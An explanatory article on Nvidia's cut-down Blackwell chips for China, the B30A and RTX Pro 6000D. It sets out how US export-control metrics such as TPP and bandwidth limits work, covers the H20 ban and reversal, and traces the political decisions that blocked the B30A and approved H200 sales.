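# Nvidia's B30A and RTX Pro 6000D: cut-down Blackwell chips for China

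## US limits on AI chips for China up to August 2025

The B30A and the RTX Pro 6000D are two AI chips that Nvidia prepared for China in 2025. Both are reduced versions of Blackwell, Nvidia's chip generation at the time. The B30A was to have about half the power of the flagship B300, which put it far above US limits on chip exports to China, and in November 2025 the US government refused to make an exception for it. Nvidia built the weaker RTX Pro 6000D to stay under the limits, but the Chinese government stopped its sales. The US rules behind both designs took shape between 2022 and the summer of 2025, largely in response to earlier chips that Nvidia had cut down for China, the last of which was the H20.

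### What an AI chip does

Running an AI model involves a very long series of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. Nvidia's chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), do many thousands of these at the same time. The chip calculates on its die, a piece of silicon up to about three centimetres across, but must first fetch the model's numbers from separate memory. The memory's bandwidth is the amount of data it can deliver each second. The most powerful AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the die. Ordinary graphics cards use GDDR memory, which is cheaper and slower.

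Either the die or the memory can limit a chip's performance, depending on the task. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to fit huge amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Training is usually limited by the speed of the die and inference by the bandwidth of the memory, as the think tank IFP explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). A model writes its answer one fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip must reread the model's numbers but does fairly little arithmetic on them. A chip with a slow die and fast memory can therefore be poor for training but good for inference.

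No single chip can train a leading model in a reasonable time, so buyers join thousands of chips into clusters. In June 2025, the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI held 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell units, by IFP's count. The H100 and H200 belong to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Chips working on one model constantly exchange results, and Nvidia sells a fast connection called NVLink for this purpose. Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that August, that NVLink has 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe, the standard connection inside computers.

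Clusters also weaken any export rule based on the power of individual chips. IFP argues that if buyers can network two chip models in similar ways, the power of each chip matters less than the computing they get per dollar, because they can make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them. Using more chips raises networking and energy costs, which made up 19% and 10% of the cost of IFP's reference cluster.

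### The performance test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with a slower NVLink, and BIS brought those under control a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The new test appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It rests on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

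TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bits in each number)

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chip makers count it as two operations on their datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the length of the numbers in bits. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles a chip's speed at some loss of accuracy, and multiplying by the length cancels out that gain. If a chip handles several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. BIS ignores the larger figures that makers quote for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip can skip zeros.

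A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China whatever its size. A chip reaches that level at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The threshold falls to 1,600 for chips with a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of 5.92 or more. Without the density rule, a maker could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, for the buyer to network together. At a TPP of 1,600, the rule applies to any die smaller than about 270 square millimetres.

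Below these thresholds, BIS set another tier, which shaped the H20. It covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density below 1.6 only if it has more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area of a Hopper die, so the practical TPP limit for a data-centre chip with one die is 2,400 rather than 4,800. Chips that their maker neither designs nor markets for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

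For chips well above the threshold, such as the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged applications for China under a "presumption of denial". Some lawyers regard that as an effective ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). TPP has remained the official measure, and in August 2026 BIS still required applicants to state the total TPP of each AI item they wanted to export.

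The H20, which Nvidia announced in November 2023, shows how closely a designer can work to such numbers. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 296 trillion 8-bit ones, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Either way the TPP comes to 2,368:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

That TPP of 2,368 is 32 below the 2,400 threshold, but the density limit still applies because the TPP is above 1,600. EvoKernel's specification sheet *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* lists the full Hopper die at 814 square millimetres. Dividing 2,368 by 814 gives a density of about 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. Nvidia had kept the full-size die and switched off many of its cores, which lowered both the TPP and the density because the area stayed the same. The research firm SemiAnalysis described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

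### The bandwidth limit of April 2025

TPP does not count memory, and Nvidia had cut the H20's memory very little. The table compares the H20 with the H200, the strongest Hopper chip, using specifications from Wccftech and EvoKernel. The TPP and density rows come from the formulas above.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| TPP | about 2,370 | about 15,800 |
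| Performance density | about 2.9 | about 19.4 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 4.8 TB per second |
| NVLink bandwidth | 900 GB per second | 900 GB per second |

The H20 has 15% of the H200's arithmetic throughput and 83% of its memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis rated the H20 more than 20% faster at language model inference than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China.

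On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence, as would any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing. Five days later the government added that the requirement would stay in force indefinitely. The filing gave no figures, but Intel gave some to its Chinese customers. It told them that a chip would need a licence if it reached 1,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input-output bandwidth, or 1,700 for the two together, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) and in The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*. These figures are less certain than the published TPP rule because they come from a press account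 of one company's message to its clients.

If the reported limits are right, the H20 far exceeded two of them. Its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit of 1.4 terabytes a second, and its memory and NVLink bandwidth together come to 4.9 terabytes a second, against a limit of 1.7. Its NVLink speed alone would have been within the limit.

The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* gives some support for this concern. It quotes an outside group which wrote that the Chinese internet company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of an existing rule on supercomputers. This was the group's interpretation, not a BIS finding. It is consistent with a weakness of per-chip limits, which is that a buyer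 with enough H20s can still train on them, though less efficiently.

Nvidia first expected the ban to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter, in which it had still sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s.

### The reversal and the 15% arrangement

The ban lasted about three months. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang visited the White House, the administration assured Nvidia and rival AMD that it would allow sales of their China chips, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. Fortune (2025) described the change as part of a US-China trade truce.

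President Trump defended H20 sales to China by calling the chip "obsolete". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, rejected that standard in a letter of 18 July, which the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) summarises. He argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips that Chinese firms could make in quantity, and that it was far ahead of them, especially in memory. He proposed a "floating technical benchmark" that would stay just above whatever China could produce. The H20's arithmetic speed supports Trump's view, since it was far below that of the chips American buyers could get. Its memory bandwidth, which limits speed in most inference work, supports Moolenaar's, since it was close to the best of its generation.

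Supporters of sales also argued that Chinese companies that bought American chips might stay reliant on American suppliers, while a ban would give them more reason to develop their own. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance and pushed out foreign firms as domestic ones caught up.

On 11 August Trump said that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China in return for permitting them. Ruwitch (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* that Trump had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained it down. News reports described the same terms for AMD's MI308 chip. The legal authority for the deal was unclear.

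The 15% revenue share faced two legal obstacles. The US Constitution forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law under which BIS issues licences, bars any fee in connection with a licence application. The courts do allow a "user fee" on exports, which is a payment for a government service. The Congressional Research Service notes that they are less likely to accept a fee that depends on the quantity or value of the goods, as a 15% share of revenue does. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees, however, and it is hard to see who would bring the case. In the same analysis, the Service says of a later version of the arrangement that a chip company might have little interest in suing, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences.

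The deal had not led to any H20 shipments by the earnings call of 27 August, according to Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress. She said the US government had begun reviewing licence applications in late July and had since granted licences to a few Chinese customers. Officials had said they expected the 15%, but no regulation required it. Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter, but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if what it called geopolitical issues were resolved. Some of those issues were with Beijing, where regulators had summoned the company in July over possible "backdoors" in the chip.

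### Two ways to sell Blackwell in China

Nvidia could now build a Blackwell chip that stayed under the limits, or it could ask for an exception to them.

Staying under the limits had become much harder since April. A data-centre chip had to keep its TPP below about 2,400 and its memory bandwidth below a reported 1.4 terabytes a second. The H200 gets 4.8 terabytes a second from six stacks of HBM, or 0.8 from each, so even two such stacks would exceed the bandwidth limit. Washington had also restricted sales of HBM itself to China since December 2024 because it considered the memory critical for AI, as the think tank CSIS explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. That left Nvidia with GDDR memory and a connection slower than NVLink, so the resulting card would suit inference and smaller jobs. The Congressional Research Service dates Nvidia's plans for a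 Blackwell product with GDDR memory to May 2025, within weeks of the H20 ban. This approach led to the RTX Pro 6000D.

With an exception, Nvidia could keep both HBM and NVLink and sell a chip that Chinese companies could use for training. The chip would need a licence that BIS would normally refuse under its own rules. But Trump had just shown with the H20 that he was willing to overrule such a refusal and set a price for doing so, and on 11 August he hinted that he might also negotiate over a weakened Blackwell. On the call two weeks later, Kress said that Nvidia was still pressing the government "to approve Blackwell for China", by which it meant the B30A.

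## The B30A proposal, August to October 2025

While defending the 15% arrangement for the H20 on 11 August 2025, Trump told reporters that he might also let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell. He suggested taking "30% to 50% off of it", according to The Sun's *Trump considers allowing Nvidia to sell AI chips in China*. Ruwitch (2025), reporting for NPR, took the percentages to mean the government's share of the sales, but most later accounts took them to mean a reduction in performance, which fits his words better.

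Eight days later Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that Nvidia was developing a chip for China, tentatively called the B30A, with one die and about half the computing power of the two-die B300. The chip would also have HBM and NVLink, according to *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025). The specifications were not final, but Nvidia hoped to send samples to Chinese customers in September. Nvidia said only that it evaluated a variety of products so that it could compete "to the extent that governments allow". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues export licences, told CNBC that he had heard Huang pitch to the president and that Trump would decide.

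Huang confirmed the talks on 22 August during a visit to Taiwan. He said that he was offering China a data-centre chip to follow the H20, but that the decision was not Nvidia's: "It's up to, of course, the United States government" (Kurtenbach, 2025). He did not confirm the chip's specifications, which still came from anonymous sources.

### The reported design

Reuters' sources described the chip only in outline. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* gives exact figures, marked as rumours: four HBM stacks holding 144 GB, a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, and 7,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Each figure is exactly half the B300's, so they may simply have been calculated by halving that chip's specifications.

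Two more anonymous people, who knew of procurement discussions in China, expected the B30A to cost about double the H20, which then sold for $10,000 to $12,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025). The most detailed analysis of the proposal, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), uses prices of $22,500 for a B30A and $53,000 for a B300.

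| | H20 | B30A (reported) | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB per second | 4 TB per second | 8 TB per second |
| Peak operations per second | 296 trillion (8-bit) | 7,500 trillion (4-bit) | 15,000 trillion (4-bit) |
| TPP | about 2,370 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Price | $10,000–12,000 | $20,000–24,000 | about $53,000 |

IFP points out that making the B30A half a B300 would also have required few design changes and let Nvidia shift production between the two chips depending on demand and on whether the US government approved the B30A. Tom's Hardware adds that a single die with four memory stacks probably fits a simpler and cheaper type of packaging. It was unclear whether Nvidia would also reduce the number of NVLink connections.

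The Wall Street Journal published a conflicting account, which Notebookcheck's *Nvidia pitches new B30 chip to Washington for China* summarises. People familiar with the talks described a "B30" with up to 80% of the peak performance of a full Blackwell. If they meant the B300, the B30 was much stronger than the B30A and outside the range Trump had mentioned. But they may have meant the B200, an earlier Blackwell that Tom's Hardware lists at 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. The B30A's 7,500 trillion is 75% of that, so the two reports could describe the same chip.

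### Comparison with the export limits

Tom's Hardware assumed that the B30A would comply with US export controls, but its own figures put the chip far above them. Its TPP, the trillions of operations per second times the bits in each number, comes to:

7,500 × 4 = 30,000

That is more than 12 times the TPP of the H20. It is also about 6 times 4,800, the level at which any chip needs a licence for China, and more than 18 times 1,600, the level for chips with a high performance density. IFP quotes only the 18-fold figure. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest possible die at about 850 square millimetres, which implies that the B30A would have had a density of at least 35, against a limit of 5.92. If a designer kept a die of that size and switched off cores, however, the 4,800 threshold would matter more, because the density would already have fallen to about 5.6 at that TPP. The chip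 would then still face the lower tier for data-centre products that had shaped the H20.

Trump's 30% to 50% reduction would have left a B300 far above the existing rules' TPP threshold of 4,800. The B300 has a TPP of 60,000, so the reduction would have brought it down to between 30,000 and 42,000. Nvidia would have had to cut it by 92% to reach 4,800.

One of Reuters' sources said the B30A would be up to six times as powerful as the H20, which is half the multiple that TPP suggests. The gap probably arises because TPP counts a chip's best result across number formats. The B30A's best result comes from 4-bit arithmetic, for which Tom's Hardware lists no H20 speed. At 16 bits, half a B200 would be 7.6 times as fast as an H20. Training usually needs more precision than inference, so the smaller multiple is probably the better guide to what a Chinese developer would have gained in training. The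 B30A offered no gain over the H20 in memory bandwidth.

### Building a cluster from half-size chips

Two B30As contain the same silicon and memory as one B300. A Chinese company could therefore match an American B300 cluster by ordering twice as many chips, a solution that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called "rather simple" in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

The larger number of chips does add some cost. IFP estimated how much by comparing a B30A cluster with a B300 cluster of equal arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. It took the B300 cluster's costs as 71% servers, 19% networking and 10% energy, based on Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters that companies had used to train leading models. It then multiplied each share by the relative cost of the B30A version:

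0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

A buyer would pay about 24% more for B30As than for B300s with the same total capacity. Networking costs double because there are twice as many chips to connect. The estimate for server costs is based on Hopper prices. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 10 times as much as a single H200, and an eight-chip H20 server about 13 times as much as a single H20. The H20 ratio is higher because the chip is cheaper, while the other parts of the server cost much the same. Applying these ratios to Blackwell prices gives $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server, so two B30A servers cost 1.1 times as much as one B300 server.

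The energy figure also comes from Hopper. An H200 server draws 2.4 times the power of an H20 server, and IFP assumed the same ratio for the new chips. That assumption is the weakest step, because Nvidia made the H20 by switching off most of a large die, whereas the B30A would have been half of a B300 running at full speed. If two B30A servers drew as much power as one B300 server, the total would rise only to 1.26. The price matters more, since the extra cost falls to 16% at $20,000 a chip and rises to 30% at $24,000. IFP also assumed that both clusters would last equally long and reach a similar share of their peak speed.

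None of these changes would make the B30A a serious handicap. IFP thought state subsidies could easily cover the extra cost. By contrast, the H20 offered less than a twelfth of the B30A's TPP at half its price, so matching B300s with H20s would cost much more than with B30As.

### Nine scenarios for 2026

The B30A's effect on China's total computing power would have depended on how many Nvidia sold. IFP worked out nine scenarios for 2026. It assumed that US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000, and that American buyers would get three quarters of the US chips that did not go to China. The table shows how much new computing power the United States would acquire for each unit that China acquired.

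| US chips reaching China | Elastic supply | Inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| No legal sales, 4% of US output smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| B30As equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| B30As equal to 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all US companies' planned output | 1.6 | 0.9 |

When supply is elastic, manufacturers can make additional chips for China without taking any from other customers. A shortage of HBM or packaging capacity would make supply inelastic, and each chip for China would then reduce the supply for other customers, since two B30As use the same materials as one B300. The last figure in the table means that China would acquire 1.1 times as much as the United States.

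The 26% is the share of revenue Nvidia earned in China before the 2022 controls. For the 45%, IFP pointed to 2024, when Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking equipment and several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. The smuggling rate is based on an estimate by the think tank CNAS that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

IFP's text appears to contain a misprint in the scenario where all US companies sell to China and supply is elastic. IFP writes that China buys 31% of planned output and also accounts for 31% of revenue, but both can't be true if production grows to serve China. If China bought 31% of planned output, it would receive only 24% of the enlarged total (0.31 ÷ 1.31), and the US advantage would be 2.2-fold. If it bought 45%, it would receive 31% of the total (0.45 ÷ 1.45), and the US would have the 1.6-fold advantage that IFP reports.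 The first 31% should therefore almost certainly be 45%. The other eight results follow from the stated assumptions.

IFP's summary compares the 31-fold advantage with one of less than fourfold after B30A sales. This overstates the effect of the decision, because the 31-fold figure requires an end to smuggling as well as a ban. With smuggling at the rate IFP assumed, approving the B30A would have reduced the advantage from about 11-fold to between 4-fold and 1.7-fold. Smuggling may have exceeded that rate. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If all of them were H200s in standard servers, that would be about 1.2 million chips, or 310,000 B300-equivalents, compared with the 276,000 that IFP assumed for 2026. The 1.5 gigawatts may have accumulated over several years, but the B300-equivalent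 would be higher if some of the chips were newer than the H200.

The scenarios also include only one year's new chips. IFP estimated the existing US advantage in AI supercomputing at about fivefold. Sales at the 26% level would have slowly reduced that lead, while a ban would have widened it.

### Huang's case for selling

Huang argued that the United States would lose more by giving up the Chinese market than by supplying it. He valued the market at $50 billion (Gordon, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, 2025). He said Nvidia's share of it had fallen from about 95% to nearly nothing. He told the Associated Press that the company had been "competing just fine" before export controls "banned Nvidia out of China" (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). The brokerage Bernstein estimated a smaller fall, putting Nvidia's 2025 share at about 40%, level with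 Huawei's, though it forecast only 8% for 2026.

Huang's wider argument was that as long as Chinese developers stayed with Nvidia, their models would run best on American hardware, and so would the products that others built from those models. Developers who use Nvidia's chips build on its programming system, CUDA, and have to rework their code to switch to other chips. Huang later warned about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek releasing a model on Huawei's chips first, which he called "a horrible outcome for our nation", according to the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*. Lutnick made a similar case for the H20, saying that the US strategy was to keep China reliant on American technology.

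Supporters of exports added that each Nvidia sale would take revenue from Huawei, leaving it less money to improve its chips and compete abroad.

If Nvidia had succeeded and the $50 billion had been spent entirely on B30As at $22,500 each, it would have bought 2.2 million chips, equivalent to 1.1 million B300s. That is almost exactly the number in IFP's 26% scenario, which leaves the United States with a three- to fourfold advantage.

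### Huawei's output and Beijing's protection

Critics replied that Huawei could not fill the gap. IFP collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 production, which ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% to 4% of US output. Huawei relied heavily on stockpiled foreign dies and HBM. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and to make fewer AI chips in 2026 than the 805,000 they forecast for 2025. Since Huawei already sold every chip it could make, competition from Nvidia would not reduce its revenue.

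The forecast of a decline proved wrong. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei would raise production from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million that year. About half would be a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably avoids the shortage by using slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. At IFP's conversion rate, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 232,000 B300-equivalents, well above the 62,000 to 160,000 that IFP had expected. But Nvidia's output also grew faster than IFP had forecast, so Huawei still produced less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei also could not meet demand. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted the company's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up".

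The critics also replied that Beijing would make sure Huawei had customers, whatever Washington allowed. IFP expected China to reserve part of its market for domestic chips, for instance by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. In the autumn of 2025, Chinese regulators were already blocking purchases of Nvidia's weaker products. IFP, like Patel and colleagues, thought these restrictions might be temporary, or a tactic to obtain the B30A.

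It lasted longer than they expected. In the spring of 2026 Beijing was still telling technology companies to support domestic producers and to use Nvidia's chips only abroad, according to a Financial Times source. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the research firm TrendForce forecast a fall in foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market from 34% to 21%. These figures support the critics' argument about protected demand but weaken IFP's more alarming scenarios, since Nvidia could not have sold 45% of its output to companies that Beijing had told not to buy.

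The evidence on developers is mixed. DeepSeek worked with Huawei's 950PR for its V4 model in 2026, much as Huang had feared, but people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had done most of the training on Nvidia chips. Even without the B30A, Chinese developers still relied on Nvidia for training, while Huawei gained ground in inference. Patel and colleagues had argued that companies can readily use different chips for training and inference, citing the American developer Anthropic, which trained its Claude 4 models on two makers' chips and ran them on three. They also pointed out that Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips in other countries. Renting also kept those companies dependent on American technology, and the United States could later cut off their access, which it could not do with chips already in China.

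## Washington's refusal of the B30A and approval of the H200

The US government decided against the B30A in the days around Trump's summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Less than six weeks later it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip.

### The Busan summit

On 29 October Trump said he might talk to Xi about Nvidia's "super-duper" Blackwell chip, according to StratNews Global's *US Experts Oppose Nvidia Chip Sales To China*. The remark revived the idea of selling China a weakened Blackwell, which he had raised in August.

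The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 November that Huang had pressed Trump to raise the matter and that Trump had meant to do so. According to a summary in Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang's Lobbying Fails as 'Blackwell' Excluded from Talks*, Trump met strong opposition while preparing for the summit from Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who argued that the sales would threaten national security. The Decoder's *Trump advisers block plan to ease Nvidia chip exports to China* adds that they feared the chips would strengthen Chinese data centres that could be used against the United States. Both summaries call the opposition nearly unanimous, which suggests that some adviser favoured the sale, but neither names one. Lutnick had defended H20 sales that summer as a way to keep China reliant on American technology, but he evidently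 did not think the argument covered Blackwell.

After the meeting Trump said that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's access to China in general but not Blackwell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). In a CBS interview on 2 November he said that he would not let anybody "other than the United States" have the most advanced chips. It was still unclear whether this ruled out the B30A, which has half the power of a B300 and so might not count as one of the most advanced.

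### Opposition in Congress

Moolenaar, who had opposed the H20 sales in July, said selling China Nvidia's most advanced AI chip would be like "handing Iran weapons-grade uranium". Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and 11 other Democratic senators urged Trump not to relax the chip restrictions to get a trade deal. "We would be trading China our most advanced technology for soybean purchases," said Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy at the State Department until that summer.

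Nvidia replied that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Even if that was true, it did not address the concern about commercial AI. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) pointed out that Chinese developers consistently named the shortage of chips as the main limit on their progress.

Moolenaar had already proposed an alternative in August, described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. The United States would sell only chips slightly better than the best that China could make in quantity, and would also hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of its own. Buyers could not have got around a cap on the total by ordering more chips, but the cap would have left almost no room for sales. IFP estimated that the United States had a fivefold lead in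 AI supercomputing, which would put China at about 20% of the American total, twice the proposed cap. If the cap applied only to new chips, smuggling at the rate IFP assumed would have used up nearly all of it by bringing China's new computing power in 2026 to about 9% of America's.

Congress was also considering two bills, neither of which would have banned the B30A outright. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a safeguard against smuggling, such as a way to check their location. Supporters of the GAIN AI Act tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House backing, and Congress dropped it from the 2025 bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

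### The refusal of the B30A

On 6 November the news site The Information reported, citing three people, that the White House had told other federal agencies it would not let Nvidia sell the B30A to China. ARY News carried Reuters' summary of the report as *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers. Two Nvidia employees said the company was changing the design, hoping the administration would reconsider.

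Nvidia would have had to cut the B30A's TPP by 84% to reach the written limit of 4,800, and by 92% to get below the lower limit for data-centre chips. The redesign could therefore succeed only if Trump agreed to an exception.

The White House did not immediately comment to Reuters, but The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* says a White House official confirmed the ban. Neither account cites a published order or a formal licence denial. The government could refuse without a new rule because BIS already presumed that it would deny licences for chips this powerful.

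Nvidia told Reuters that it had "zero share in China’s highly competitive market for datacenter compute" and did not include the market in its forecasts. Huang told the Financial Times that China "will win" the AI race, blaming "cynicism" in the West and the prospect of 50 new sets of regulations from US states. He also said that Chinese electricity subsidies let companies run less efficient domestic chips at an acceptable cost. The Financial Times had reported that the subsidies covered up to half the energy bills of large data centres. However, the subsidies do not increase the supply of chips, and SemiAnalysis had written that April that China had "no power constraints, just silicon constraints".

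It is unclear how many B30As Nvidia could have sold. That same week, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete. The Decoder reported that people familiar with the matter still thought Beijing might allow the B30A because it would speed up training.

### The approval of the H200

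Bloomberg reported on 21 November that US officials had begun discussing H200 sales to China. Three days later Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). News came on 8 December that the government would allow the sales, which Trump said would be limited to "approved" customers, under conditions to protect national security.

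The decision reportedly rested on an assessment of Huawei. Officials had found that its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses top Blackwell chips, and they expected Huawei to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If Huawei was about to catch up, withholding an older Nvidia chip would achieve little. The administration also hoped that Nvidia would take revenue from Chinese chipmakers.

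Moolenaar disputed the assessment in a 12 December letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) published. CloudMatrix matched Nvidia's system only by using more than five times as many chips (384 against 72). Moolenaar also cited an analysis that found the 910C's critical parts came from Taiwan and South Korea, so Huawei could not count on making more of them in China.

Later figures support him on production. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 implies at most about 750,000 910Cs. The H200 was also about 30% more powerful than the 910C, according to Phillips-Robins, and Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027.

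The government's share of the proceeds rose from the 15% planned for the H20 to 25% for the H200, collected as a tariff. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, and that chips bound for China had to enter the United States first, where the tariff was charged. The US Constitution bans taxes on exports but not on imports, so this route probably made the payment easier to defend.

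BIS released the new licensing rule on 13 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review, subject to security conditions. Applicants also had to certify that American customers would face no delays and that exports to China would not divert factory capacity from chips for American buyers.

This requirement resembled the GAIN AI Act, and Moolenaar praised it in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2026). But he doubted that Nvidia could meet it. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have to make the other 1.3 million with the same scarce type of high-bandwidth memory it used in Blackwell.

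### Were the two decisions consistent?

By the official measure, the B30A would have been about twice as powerful as the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 by a much larger factor.

| | H20 | H200 | B30A (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 2,370 | about 15,800 | about 30,000 |
| TPP relative to the H20 | 1 | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | about 2,500 trillion |
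| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 4.8 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second |

The B30A's 8-bit speed in the table is half of the 5,000 trillion operations a second that IFP uses for a full Blackwell chip.

TPP makes the gap between the H200 and the B30A look larger than it was for most work at the time, because the B30A's figure is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips like the H200 cannot do directly. In December 2025, IFP found no evidence that leading developers were using 4-bit arithmetic at scale for training. At 8 bits, which they used more often, the B30A would have been only about 26% faster than the H200. The H200, which the government approved, has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, making it the better chip for much inference work.

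The H200 and B30A differ more clearly in cost. IFP estimated that a Chinese company would pay about 50% more for an H200 training cluster than an American company would for a B300 cluster of the same power. It put the extra cost for B30As at 20%, though its cost breakdown implies 24%. By IFP's figures, a Chinese developer would have paid about a quarter more to train on H200s than on B30As (1.50 ÷ 1.20 = 1.25), a handicap that a state subsidy could cover.

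The decisions are consistent with what Trump said on 2 November, since he blocked exports of the newest generation and allowed exports of the previous one. They are less consistent with his advisers' reported objection that Blackwell would strengthen Chinese data centres, because H200s would do so too. The best argument for treating the chips differently is that Blackwell's advantage will grow towards the nearly twofold gap in TPP as developers learn to use 4-bit arithmetic.

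The number of chips mattered more than the choice between the two models. Two million H200s have slightly more combined TPP than one million B30As. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the US advantage in new computing power to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. For Blackwell sales, it estimated a range from a fourfold US advantage to a slight Chinese lead.

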